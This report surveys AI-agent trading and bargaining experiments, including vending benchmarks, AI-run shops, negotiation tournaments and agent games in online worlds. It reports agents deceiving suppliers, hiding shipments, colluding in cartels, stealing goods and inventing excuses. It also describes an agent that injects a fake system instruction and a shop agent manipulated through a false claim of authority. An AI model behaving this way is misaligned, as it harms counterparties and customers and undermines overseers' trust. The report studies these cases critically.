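xAI's Grok 4.7 told a supplier that another wholesaler charged $2.45 when the real price was $2.55. It also lied to rivals, refused most refunds, and wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. The note is more worrying than the false price because an agent that consults its notes can repeat the behaviour long after it has forgotten the original case.

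GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. It won three of the four Arena games. Its solo average was 93% of Astra's. The fees for using it were $104 a run, compared with $810 for Astra.

Andon Labs also runs a competition in the real world, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models invent their own businesses and try to make the most profit. The 15 businesses on display, which included a same-day service for funeral programmes, had made 12 sales between them. Each had lost between $18 and $503.

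### Solo scores are not Arena wins

Press reports have sometimes confused the solo and competitive versions of the game. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 playing alone, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes that figure as the result of a year of competition. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also gives it as the highest average balance in an account of the competing machines. The mistake makes it look as if Opus 5 beat its rivals by cheating them. Opus 5 came second in the Arena round for which TechFeed gives balances.

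| Model | Solo average | Arena average or result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Formed a cartel with all three rivals |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Behind GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Ahead of Opus 4.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | About $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 | – | About $3,200 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
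| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Arena balances can be compared only within a round because the rivals change between rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in one round, and GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 competed in another.

The agents that earned more alone did not always earn more against rivals. Alone, GPT-5.5 made about $3,400 less than Opus 4.7, but it made more in the Arena. GPT-5.6 Sol also made less than Opus 5 alone and more in the Arena. Competition also reduced agents' earnings. GPT-6 Sol made 27% less in the Arena than alone, Grok 4.7 made 25% less, and Opus 5.5 made 12% less. Negotiating with suppliers and keeping a machine full help in both versions, but the Arena also tests how an agent responds when a nearby rival sells the same drink for slightly less.

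The small number of runs makes close results uncertain. Opus 5's solo record was $245 above Opus 4.7's score, while Andon Labs lists margins of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 and ±$1,181 for Opus 4.7. In the September Arena, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 finished $164 apart after four games, effectively a tie. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* also lists solo results, but takes them from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so it is not a second measurement.

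The runs are also long, with thousands of messages that give a model many chances to lie or refuse a refund. Even a handful of runs can therefore show that a model sometimes does so, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would with different suppliers or rivals.

### Did the prompt tell them to cheat?

A common objection is that the models did what they were told. The system prompt tells an agent that its primary goal is to maximise profits and its bank balance, and that the balance is all that counts. People discussing the results have also quoted a stronger instruction to "do whatever it takes" to maximise the balance. On this view, a model that invents a quote is following orders, like a person who lies in a game of Diplomacy.

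However, the prompt did not make misconduct unavoidable, because models with the same instructions behaved very differently. Opus 4.7 refused every refund, while GPT-5.5 paid every one. Opus 5 colluded in every Arena game and Opus 5.5 in none. A model also did not need to lie to get a high score, since GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned more when playing alone than any of the models that did.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, defended the design in a talk at AI Engineer (2026). He wanted to know whether a test could reveal misconduct that the agent hadn't been asked to commit, and gave tax fraud as an example. Someone who gets away with tax fraud keeps more money, so anyone told to make money has a reason to commit it. Employers still expect staff to understand that "increase profits" doesn't include fraud. A company that puts an agent in charge of purchasing will probably tell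 it to save money, and would want to know if the agent takes this as permission to lie.

The comparison with Diplomacy is also imperfect, because Diplomacy players know and accept that their allies may lie to them. The vending-machine prompt describes a business with suppliers and customers, and does not say that deceiving them is part of the game. Some of the simulated suppliers cheat, which might make an agent less scrupulous with all suppliers, but their cheating can't excuse withholding a refund from a customer with a faulty item.

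The prompt could still matter a great deal. One model might treat "whatever it takes" as permission to lie, and another as encouragement to work hard. The first might behave well without the phrase. Fish and colleagues found that much subtler changes in wording altered the prices their agents charged. But an instruction to maximise karma aggressively did not increase harmful choices in the meme game, so such instructions do not always make models behave worse.

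Comparing models under one prompt shows that the choice of model matters, but measuring how much the instruction contributes requires testing the same model with different prompts. A good start would be to run Opus 5 again with an added sentence asking it to keep its promises and obey competition law. If the cartels disappeared, companies could prevent much of this behaviour with a clearer prompt, but if they continued, the instruction to make money would do little to excuse them.

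## Agents that bargain and trade with people, 2025 and 2026

The agents in the vending-machine games dealt only with other programs. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 involved people. In some, an agent bargained against a person. In one, agents bargained on behalf of people, who then had to hand over the goods. In the largest, agents bargained against each other, and people only wrote the agents' instructions. Each arrangement needs to be tested separately, because an agent that gets its owner a good price from another agent may still be easy for a person to fool.

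### People and programs in the same trading game

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had people and agents play the same game under the same conditions. They presented the study at IUI 2026, a conference on user interfaces. The game works as follows:

1. Three players each start with 10 chips of every colour. There are two, three or four colours, depending on the version.
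2. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For each other colour, every player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00, which the computer draws at random.
3. On their turn, a player offers some chips of one colour for some chips of another.
4. The other two decide at the same time whether to accept. If both accept, the computer picks one of them at random.
5. After each player has made three offers, players earn the increase in the value of their chips.

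The researchers recruited 216 people in the United States to play in groups of three. Each person played two games and received $4 plus their gain from one of them, for an average of $12.24. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and groups of "Bayesian" agents.

The Bayesian agent is a program written for this game. It assigns a probability to each set of values the other players might have, and rules out sets that don't fit their answers. It then offers the trade with the highest expected gain. It would offer a trade worth $3 with a 50% chance of acceptance rather than one worth $1 that is certain to be accepted.

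The table shows how much each type of group gained, as a share of the most it could have gained without leaving any player worse off.

| Group | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The differences between people and GPT-4o could easily be due to chance. The Bayesian agents did clearly better than people with three or four colours, but not with two.

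People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. In the three-colour game, people's accepted offers gave about one chip per chip requested and earned the proposer $1.21 on average. GPT-4o's gave about 1.8 chips per chip requested and earned $0.44. The Bayesian agents' gave slightly less than one and earned $3.17, but other players often rejected their offers. In the two-colour game, Gemini lost about $0.30 on its average accepted offer, despite an instruction to propose only profitable trades.

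Qian and colleagues see the one-for-one offers as a sign that people follow a fairness norm. The offers may also be a shortcut, since players can count each other's chips but can't see what the chips are worth to others. When participants described their strategies, 112 answers mentioned profit and 56 mentioned collaboration.

Group totals don't show how much money a GPT-4o agent gives up by trading generously. Suppose a seller values blue chips at $0.20 each, a buyer values them at $0.90, and both value green chips at $0.50. Selling 10 blue chips creates $7 of value, whatever the buyer pays. If the price is 10 green chips, the seller gains $3 and the buyer gains $4. If the seller asks for only 5 green chips, the seller gains $0.50 and the buyer gains $6.50. When both are GPT-4o agents, the group's total is the same at either price, because the buyer gains what the seller gives up.

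In a mixed group, a person could get it instead. The study doesn't test this because its groups never mixed, unlike the traders in IBM's auction. The study's language models also date from May 2024, and newer ones may bargain harder.

### People against a language model

Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, did put people against a model. They recruited 3,405 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and all of them played against Gemini 1.5 Flash. There were three kinds of two-player game:

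- In bargaining, the players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which usually loses value with each round of delay.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller take turns proposing a price for a product.
- In persuasion, a seller who knows whether a product is good sends the buyer a message about it, and the buyer decides whether to pay a fixed price. This happens 20 times. The seller earns money from every sale, but the buyer gains only if the product is good.

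The researchers also had 13 language models play each other. They estimated how much each type of player earned compared with Gemini 1.5 Flash in the same role:

| Role | People | Range for the 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, making the first offer | +6.6 | −6.9 to +1.4 |
| Bargaining, answering the first offer | −17.1 | −1.5 to +2.6 |
| Negotiation, seller | −26.6 | 0 to +4.0 |
| Negotiation, buyer | −14.5 | 0 to +5.3 |
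| Persuasion, seller | +20.5 | −0.1 to +6.3 |
| Persuasion, buyer | +54.8 | 0 to +28.3 |

People did either better than every model or worse than every model, depending on the role. So neither people nor models win in general, even when the opponent is one fairly weak model. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the models played against all 13 models while people played against only one, and Shapira and colleagues found that a model's results depended strongly on its opponent. A statistical adjustment may not fully correct for this.

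The bargaining result is the oddest, because the two roles are nearly the same. In the standard theory of this game, with no fixed last round, the player who goes first should offer a split that the other accepts immediately, and keep a share of:

p = (1 − δB) / (1 − δA δB)

Here δA and δB are the fractions of the money's value that the first and second players keep after each round of delay. If both lose 10% per round, the first player should get 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53%, so going first should make little difference.

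But people who went second did very badly. When the model made the first offer, that offer had a correlation of 0.63 with the model's final earnings. The correlation was only 0.18 when a person went first against the model. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people were anchoring, which means judging later offers by the first number they saw. People may instead have accepted the first offer more often, which would make it the final result. Participants received about 66 cents on average, so some may not have thought another round was worth their time.

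People did best in persuasion, but not necessarily by selling honestly. A seller earns as much from a bad product as from a good one, and the scores don't separate honest sales from misleading ones. Some participants may have thought they were playing against a person, as Cicero's opponents did, because the sample instructions call the opponent "Bob" and don't mention a program.

### Project Deal

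Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded on people's behalf. The company gave 69 of its employees in San Francisco $100 each to spend in December 2025. Claude interviewed them for less than 10 minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers went into the agent's system prompt.

The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals in Slack, the company's messaging system, without checking with the employees they represented. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees met afterwards to exchange the goods, and one discovered that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

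Agents represented both sides of each deal, so a person's result depended on how well their agent bargained against the other side's. To find out how much the model mattered, Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same people and instructions. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants did not know about this difference.

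The parallel markets let the researchers compare sales of the same item, from the same owner, under two models, which made it easier to separate the negotiator's skill from the item's quality. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku.

The averages were less dramatic:

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
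|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Selling price, for 44 items sold by both models | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Selling price, estimated from all 782 deals | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Buying price, estimated from all 782 deals | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

(The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.)

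These differences are considerable given the median price of $12. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a smaller gap in retail price negotiations, where buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. Used goods may leave more room for haggling because they have no standard price. The estimates from all 782 deals are less certain than estimates from a fully random comparison. People were randomly assigned a model, but the agents chose their own deals, and Opus may have found better opportunities.

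Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model on the price of the same item, so part of it probably reflects differences in the goods sold.

### Did people notice that they had a weaker agent?

Participants mostly did not seem to notice the difference between the models. After trading ended, they saw their results from all four markets and ranked them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. People were also slightly more satisfied with deals that Opus made. Both differences could be due to chance.

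They also rated how fair each deal was, from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. These averages may not show whether people noticed Opus's advantage. If one end of the scale meant unfair to the buyer and the other unfair to the seller, people who noticed it would rate Opus's sales toward one end and its purchases toward the other, and those ratings could cancel out in the average.

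The ranking is better evidence, but 28 people are too few to detect a modest preference. People may also care more about which items they get than about saving $2.45. The disadvantage therefore seems not to have been obvious, though some people may have been able to see it. It would be even harder to see in an ordinary market, where people never learn what a better agent would have achieved.

Nobody in this experiment lost money to a stronger model, because the only deals carried out were from one of the two markets where everyone had Opus. The price differences come from the mixed markets.

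Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but nearly all of this came from higher initial asking prices. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. Anthropic notes some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompts did affect how well their agents performed. If the model matters more than the instructions, a person with a weak agent can't do much to make up for it.

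An agent can also harm the person it represents without a stronger opponent. Stanford HAI gives the example of a buyer with a $500 budget for an iPhone. The agent negotiated the price down from $1,000 to $900 and bought the phone, $400 over budget.

### The shopkeeper that lost to its customers

People had the advantage in Project Vend, where an agent traded with them directly. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to get it to misbehave.

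Employees talked Claudius into handing out discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items, including a bag of crisps and a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. One employee had first requested a tungsten cube as a joke. When others wanted metal items too, Claudius quoted prices without checking what the items would cost, and sold them at a loss. Its largest drop in value came after it bought many metal cubes to sell and then charged less than it had paid.

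Claudius also passed up an easy profit. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind, though six cans cost $15 online. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and did not change the price when a customer pointed this out.

Claudius did not learn much from its mistakes. An employee asked why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they made up almost all of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

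Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to do what customers asked. This fits Claudius's behavior, since it refused requests for sensitive items and harmful instructions but was much less firm about prices. Asking for a discount isn't dangerous, and a model trained to be helpful may be more likely to grant one than to politely refuse.

The customers exploited the agent without any technical skill. But they were unusual in that they knew they were dealing with an AI, enjoyed testing it and faced no real consequences. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much an ordinary shop would lose.

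### What later versions changed

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and orders, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. Its prompt also required it to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. The shop expanded to New York and London, and unprofitable weeks became rare.

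Claudius also got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Cash's management.

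The researchers changed several things over the same period, so it is hard to say which helped most. They credit the new procedures and tools with much of the improvement. Employees had also started to tire of asking for discounts, which would have helped the shop even if Claudius had stayed the same.

Some employees moved on to more inventive requests. One proposed that the shop agree on January's onion price in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Others tried to buy gold bars for less than their market value. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague claimed without evidence that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it. Claudius accepted the claim, then mistakenly announced that Mihir himself had been elected the shop's chief executive.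 The people running the experiment had to reverse this.

The false vote revealed a more serious weakness than giving away a bag of crisps did, because it concerned power rather than money. Someone who really controlled the manager's decisions could have approved any number of discounts. Better bookkeeping does little to prevent this, since the agent has to judge whether someone is telling the truth about their authority.

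The shop also did badly with customers outside the company. Anthropic and Andon Labs installed a machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where people quickly manipulated the agent, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

These results look very different from the Arena, where Opus 4.7 refused every refund. But the shop used older models, and its customers were real people who could argue, invent evidence and come back the next day. Agents in the simulation were also told that only their bank balance counted. An agent could treat simulated customers too harshly and still be too lenient with real ones.

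In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a larger shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, where an agent called Luna sets prices, deals with suppliers and hires staff (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Luna started with $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna interviewed and hired employees, but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

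Luna can decide who gets a job and when they work, which Claudius could not do. But the owners gave it that role, so the shop provides little evidence about whether an agent would seek such power for itself.

### Warm and ruthless negotiators

In the largest of these experiments, AI agents negotiated only with each other, using prompts written by people. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) collected prompts from 278 people from more than 40 countries. The agents held 180,098 negotiations, including some over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. *PNAS* published the study in 2026.

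The competition copied Axelrod's format, with every agent meeting every other. The researchers scored agents on the value they got for themselves, the value they created for both sides, how quickly they finished, and the impression they left on the other agent. Another language model, GPT-4.5, read each prompt and rated its warmth and its dominance from 0 to 100. An agent could score high on both. For measures such as points earned, the researchers then estimated:

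Y = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + ε

Y is the agent's result, and ε is the part of it that warmth and dominance don't explain. β₁ is how much the result changes with warmth among equally dominant agents, and β₂ is how much it changes with dominance among equally warm agents.

Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals. When they did reach a deal, they earned fewer points from it than cold agents did. For example, suppose a warm agent closes 90 of 100 negotiations and earns $50 from each, while a ruthless one closes 60 and earns $65 from each. The warm agent makes $4,500 and the ruthless one $3,900. (These numbers are invented.)

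MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was told in its prompt that only winning mattered. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to earn much. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", did well by building rapport and then using what it had learned to get as much as it could.

The second example shows that agents should not necessarily be soft. Dominant agents also got more value for themselves in price negotiations, even counting the deals they lost. Ruthlessness failed when it drove the other side away. The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways.

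Vaccaro and colleagues compare their result to the success of "nice" strategies in Axelrod's tournaments, but the comparison is loose. A nice program in those tournaments was one that never defected first, and this strategy worked because the same players met for many rounds. The negotiating agents had no future dealings to protect, and a warm agent could still bargain hard.

### Why warmth might not work against people

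The competition tested agents only against other agents, and its main result depends on how often the other side walks away. People might walk away more or less often than agents do. Someone who badly needs a flat may put up with a rude negotiator, while someone buying a chair may leave over a small insult.

People may also learn to take advantage of a friendly agent. Each negotiation in the competition was separate, but Claudius's customers could return after one discount and ask for another. Qian and colleagues similarly suggest that people may bargain more aggressively once they realise that agents make generous offers.

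Some evidence suggests that people and agents form similar impressions of a negotiator. In a separate check, agents' ratings had a correlation of 0.576 with people's, which Vaccaro and colleagues take as a sign that their findings may extend to people. But a correlation of that size means that one set of ratings accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other, and a person can like a negotiator and still reject its price.

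Some successful methods clearly would not carry over. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction. In it, the agent asked them to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final, and falsely promised that it would not see the answers. When an opponent later proposed worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" It was among the best at getting value for itself, but other agents rated it very low.

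Few people would answer such a message by writing down their lowest price. But a person could send the same message to an agent, so the trick helps people bargaining against agents more than it helps agents bargaining against people.

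## Persistent online worlds as testbeds, 2026

Players in a persistent online world may deal with each other for years, and a ship they lose today is still gone next month. The agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, by contrast, didn't need to keep track of an opponent after a negotiation ended. In 2026, researchers and hobbyists put language-model agents into several persistent worlds, where nearly all the players were agents. The most ambitious project, which uses EVE Online, has so far produced plans but no findings.

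### What a lasting world adds

Friedman's *Trust Online* describes how reputation can deter theft in World of Warcraft. His wife played a blacksmith at level 80, then the game's highest level. A customer might give such a blacksmith materials worth 6,000 gold and trust her to return a finished item. She could keep the materials, but she would risk permanently damaging her reputation on a server with perhaps tens of thousands of players. Friedman suspects that customers would be much less willing to trust a character created a few hours earlier.

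Let G be the value of the materials, q the chance that other players find out about the theft, and L the future profit the thief loses if they do. Cheating pays when:

G > qL

Suppose q is 40%. A blacksmith who expects to earn another 20,000 gold from customers would lose 8,000 on average by cheating, more than the 6,000 she would gain. A new character who expects to earn only 1,000 would lose 400 on average, so he would profit by cheating. (Only the 6,000 figure comes from Friedman.) By the same formula, reputation is a weaker safeguard against a patient player, who can behave well for a year, become trusted with something worth far more than L, and then steal it.

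A persistent world also gives players time to accumulate wealth and power. They can buy equipment that makes next month's work easier, or rise to a position in an organisation where they control other people's property, which can give them far more power than their own wealth would.

### Why EVE Online

EVE Online launched in 2003, and thousands of players share its single universe. It has between 200,000 and 300,000 monthly users, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google's DeepMind to train AI on player actions in quarter-million-player MMORPG*.

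Players make most of what they use. They mine ore, refine it into minerals, and turn the minerals into ships and weapons, which they sell on regional markets. Goods stay where they are until someone moves them, so the same ship can cost more in a war zone than near the factories. Haulers profit from these price differences much as the merchants in Fruit Market did.

Other players can attack a hauler on the way. A destroyed ship is gone for good, although insurance may cover part of the loss. Each item in its cargo has about an even chance of surviving, and anyone can pick up what remains. In the safest areas, computer-controlled police destroy ships that attack without a legal reason, but often too late to save the victim. A gang that expects to lose its ships to the police can expect to profit when half the value of the cargo exceeds the cost of those ships.

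Suppose the gang's ships cost 300 million ISK, the game's currency. A cargo worth 1 billion would bring in 500 million on average, for a profit of 200 million. If the hauler splits the cargo between two trips, each robbery would bring in only 250 million and lose the gang 50 million. The hauler can therefore make robbery unprofitable without weapons by taking an extra trip. The destruction also keeps the factories in business, since players have to replace what they lose.

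Players organise themselves into corporations, which can own shared property and give members different rights to it. Corporations join together in alliances that hold territory and keep rivals out. The game's rules allow a great deal of deceit, and some of its best-known events began with a betrayal or an administrative mistake:

- In 2005, a group called the Guiding Hand Social Club spent about a year infiltrating a corporation on behalf of a paying client. Its members then emptied the corporation's stores and destroyed its leader's ship. Reports at the time put the losses at about $16,500.
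- In 2009, a director of Band of Brothers, one of the most powerful alliances, defected to its enemies and used his position to dissolve it. The alliance lost its formal claim to its territory without losing a battle.
- In 2014, an alliance failed to pay the bill for a star system it controlled. Its enemies moved in, and more than 7,000 players joined a battle that destroyed ships worth about $300,000.

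These cases are exceptional in more than two decades of EVE play, but they show people gaining power in ways that few simulations allow. The defecting director needed only a position that his allies had trusted him with, not a large fleet or much money.

### What DeepMind plans and what it has found

In May 2026, CCP, the company behind EVE, bought itself back from its South Korean owner, Pearl Abyss, for $120 million and became Fenris Creations. Google DeepMind took a minority stake, reportedly for millions of dollars, as part of an agreement to use the game for AI research (IceNews' *Google DeepMind invests in Icelandic gaming studio for AI research* (2026)). The law firm Ashurst, which advised Google, says the research includes long-term planning, memory and continual learning.

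Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, set out DeepMind's plan in August:

1. Research begins in an offline copy of EVE Online, separate from live players.
2. It then moves to EVE Frontier, a related game in which players can program parts of the world, to study how people and agents can coexist.
3. DeepMind would consider bringing agents to EVE Online itself, or to the shooter EVE Vanguard, only once their capabilities are mature.

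The partnership's one finished product is Aura Guidance, a help system in which DeepMind's Gemini model gives new players advice based on questions and answers from real players. As of early December 2026, the partnership appears to have released no results about agents competing for wealth or power.

Press reports differ on what DeepMind will study. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind takes a stake in EVE Online studio* describes models playing on a local server, while Tom's Hardware and Engadget's *Google just bought a stake in the maker of Eve Online* emphasise research on player behaviour. DeepMind could do both by running agents on the local server and training them on records of human play, but Moufarek and Bolton don't mention such records.

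The offline copy's obvious weakness is that it lacks people, who created most of what makes EVE interesting. It keeps the ore, ships and police but loses the traders, alliances and old grudges. DeepMind could fill it with agents, but agents that learn only from each other may not be ready to play with people, as Meta found in Diplomacy. The first stage can therefore test whether an agent can plan over months, but researchers probably won't learn how it competes with people until they test it in EVE Frontier.

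### RuneScape without people

Game designer Max Bittker has produced more with a smaller project, Loopwork's *RS-SDK*, which contains a software interface and a server for a recreation of RuneScape as it was in 2004. Agents play by writing short programs, which the interface converts into actions such as walking to a location. Bittker first tried having models read the screen and click a mouse, but they were slow and often missed, according to the Russian games site PlayGround.ru.

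Anyone can connect an agent to the public server, but Loopwork asks people not to play there themselves. Unlike in the original game, characters never tire of running and don't face the random events that once caught bots. They also gain levels faster. Chat is off by default to protect agents from scams and messages with hidden instructions, but an agent's owner can turn it on.

Bittker also built RuneBench, which tests one agent at a time in sessions of 15 or 30 minutes. He first scored agents on the total experience they gained in a skill, but the winners mostly repeated one simple task and hardly explored, so he switched to the highest rate of experience in any 15-second window. Suppose one agent earns 10 points a second for 30 minutes, while another spends 25 minutes finding a better method and then earns 40 points a second for 5 minutes. The first earns more in total, 18,000 points to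 12,000, but the second scores higher on the new measure. Bittker warns in *RuneBench* that small samples and the game's complexity make comparisons between models noisy.

On the public server, hundreds of agents using models from several companies developed an economy. Labour cost them almost nothing in the game, so wood and raw fish soon lost most of their value. But extra workers could not increase the supply of runite, a valuable ore, or of rare monsters that reappear at fixed intervals. PlayGround.ru reports that groups of agents fought for control of these sites, which resembles the fighting in Gathering. PlayGround.ru gives no count of the fights and no price records, and the agents' owners may have told them to fight.

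### The 24-agent trading experiment

In a separate experiment, 24 agents worked as miners, smiths or alchemists. In RuneScape, alchemy is a spell that turns items into coins, so a smith could presumably make armour from a miner's ore and sell it to an alchemist. The agents had to exchange goods and money without knowing whether the other side would deliver, under rules modelled on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

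To see the temptation, suppose that armour is worth 60 coins to a smith and 100 to an alchemist, and that they agree on a price of 80 (these figures are invented):

| What happens | Smith's gain | Alchemist's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 20 | 20 |
| Only the smith delivers | −60 | 100 |
| Only the alchemist pays | 80 | −80 |
| Neither delivers | 0 | 0 |

Cheating once earns the alchemist 80 coins more than an honest deal would. If the smith then refuses to trade again, the alchemist loses money overall only if they would otherwise have made more than four further deals. A good excuse makes cheating more likely to be profitable, because the smith may believe it and deliver again.

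Quinn, an alchemist run by xAI's Grok 4.6, concluded that cheating would be profitable. It took armour from smiths without paying, told them in private messages that its script had frozen, and reached second place in total gold. Gemini 4 Argon delayed payments and blamed a slow spell animation so that its partners would take longer to recognise the fraud.

Agents running Claude models were too trusting. One declined to report a cheat because the cheat had dealt honestly before, reasoning a patient fraudster could exploit. In another test, though, Claude agents working as smiths formed a cartel to fix the price they paid for ore. One of them accidentally posted the terms in public chat, where every supplier could read them.

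All these details come from PlayGround.ru, which doesn't give the number of runs, the agents' instructions or the number of agents each model controlled. Bittker's own page on RuneBench doesn't supply this information either, because it lists tests with several agents as future work. The episodes show that some models can invent excuses to keep a fraud going. They are poor evidence that Grok generally cheats more than Claude, since the difference might come from a few in-game characters in one run, and Claude Opus 5 was hardly naive in the Vending-Bench Arena.

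### A world that kept changing

SpaceMolt, another world for agents only, borrows much of its design from EVE. An agent can take one action every ten seconds. The game supports piracy, but a reporter who followed it saw mostly mining and no piracy, according to PC Gamer's *This space MMO was coded by AI, is played by AI* (2026).

At first, miners often had nobody to sell to, so the developers used their own Claude-based agent to place low-priced buy orders for common ores at every major station (SpaceMolt's *we built an economy*). These orders, which worked much like the trading post in Fruit Market, partly created the early market, and the economy depended on them for several days. The developers also noticed that agents running on a home computer had no tokens to spare for conversation and only mined and sold. An agent may therefore seem uninterested in alliances only because it has too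 few tokens to talk to other players.

### Colonies and combat in Minecraft

Minecraft players gather materials and build with them, and a server can keep running after they leave. In *Project Sid* (2024), a Minecraft experiment, AI agents took up specialised roles and followed and changed shared rules. But one of the developers told BBC Science Focus, in *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*, that they had to add mechanisms to stop the society from collapsing.

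In November 2026, researchers from Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and Olam Labs gave 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol three hours to build a thriving civilisation in Minecraft. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that the colony survived but did not thrive. Zombies killed many agents on the first night, although dying had little consequence for them, and the colonists abandoned many of their ambitious projects. Four agents later spent 11 minutes choosing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one block of wheat.

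That meeting took 44 of the agents' 9,000 minutes, or about 0.5%, so it can't explain why the colony did badly. The researchers did see a broader drift toward bureaucracy, which they compared to how groups of coding agents behave. But the study had only one colony, one model and no comparison group, so it can't show whether bureaucracy caused the failure or the zombies made the agents cautious.

The researchers also set ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents against ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents in Bed Wars, where each team attacks the other's base while defending its own. The GPT agents planned more elaborate attacks, and the Claude agents concentrated on defence. When a software fault stopped agents from breaking blocks, the GPT agents diagnosed it and shared workarounds, while several Claude agents decided that breaking blocks was impossible. The Claude team's resulting disadvantage had little to do with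 strategy, although coping with faulty tools is also a useful ability.

GPT won six of seven games of Mindustry, which combines factories with tower defence. If the teams had been equally good, one of them would still have won at least six games about 12.5% of the time. The researchers thought GPT won because its agents acted more like a hive, while the Claude agents had a leader and made decisions more democratically. They could test this by organising both teams the same way and seeing whether GPT still wins.

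None of these trials lasted long enough for reputation or inherited wealth to matter much. They also provide little evidence about greed, because the colonists had a shared goal and the teams in the other games had orders to fight.

Longer trials can be misleading too if they measure only misconduct. Fortune (2026) describes simulated towns planned to run for 15 days. Agents running Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 crimes, while those running GPT-5-mini committed two. But the GPT-5-mini town ended after seven days because its agents neglected their own survival.

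### Cost, speed and repetition

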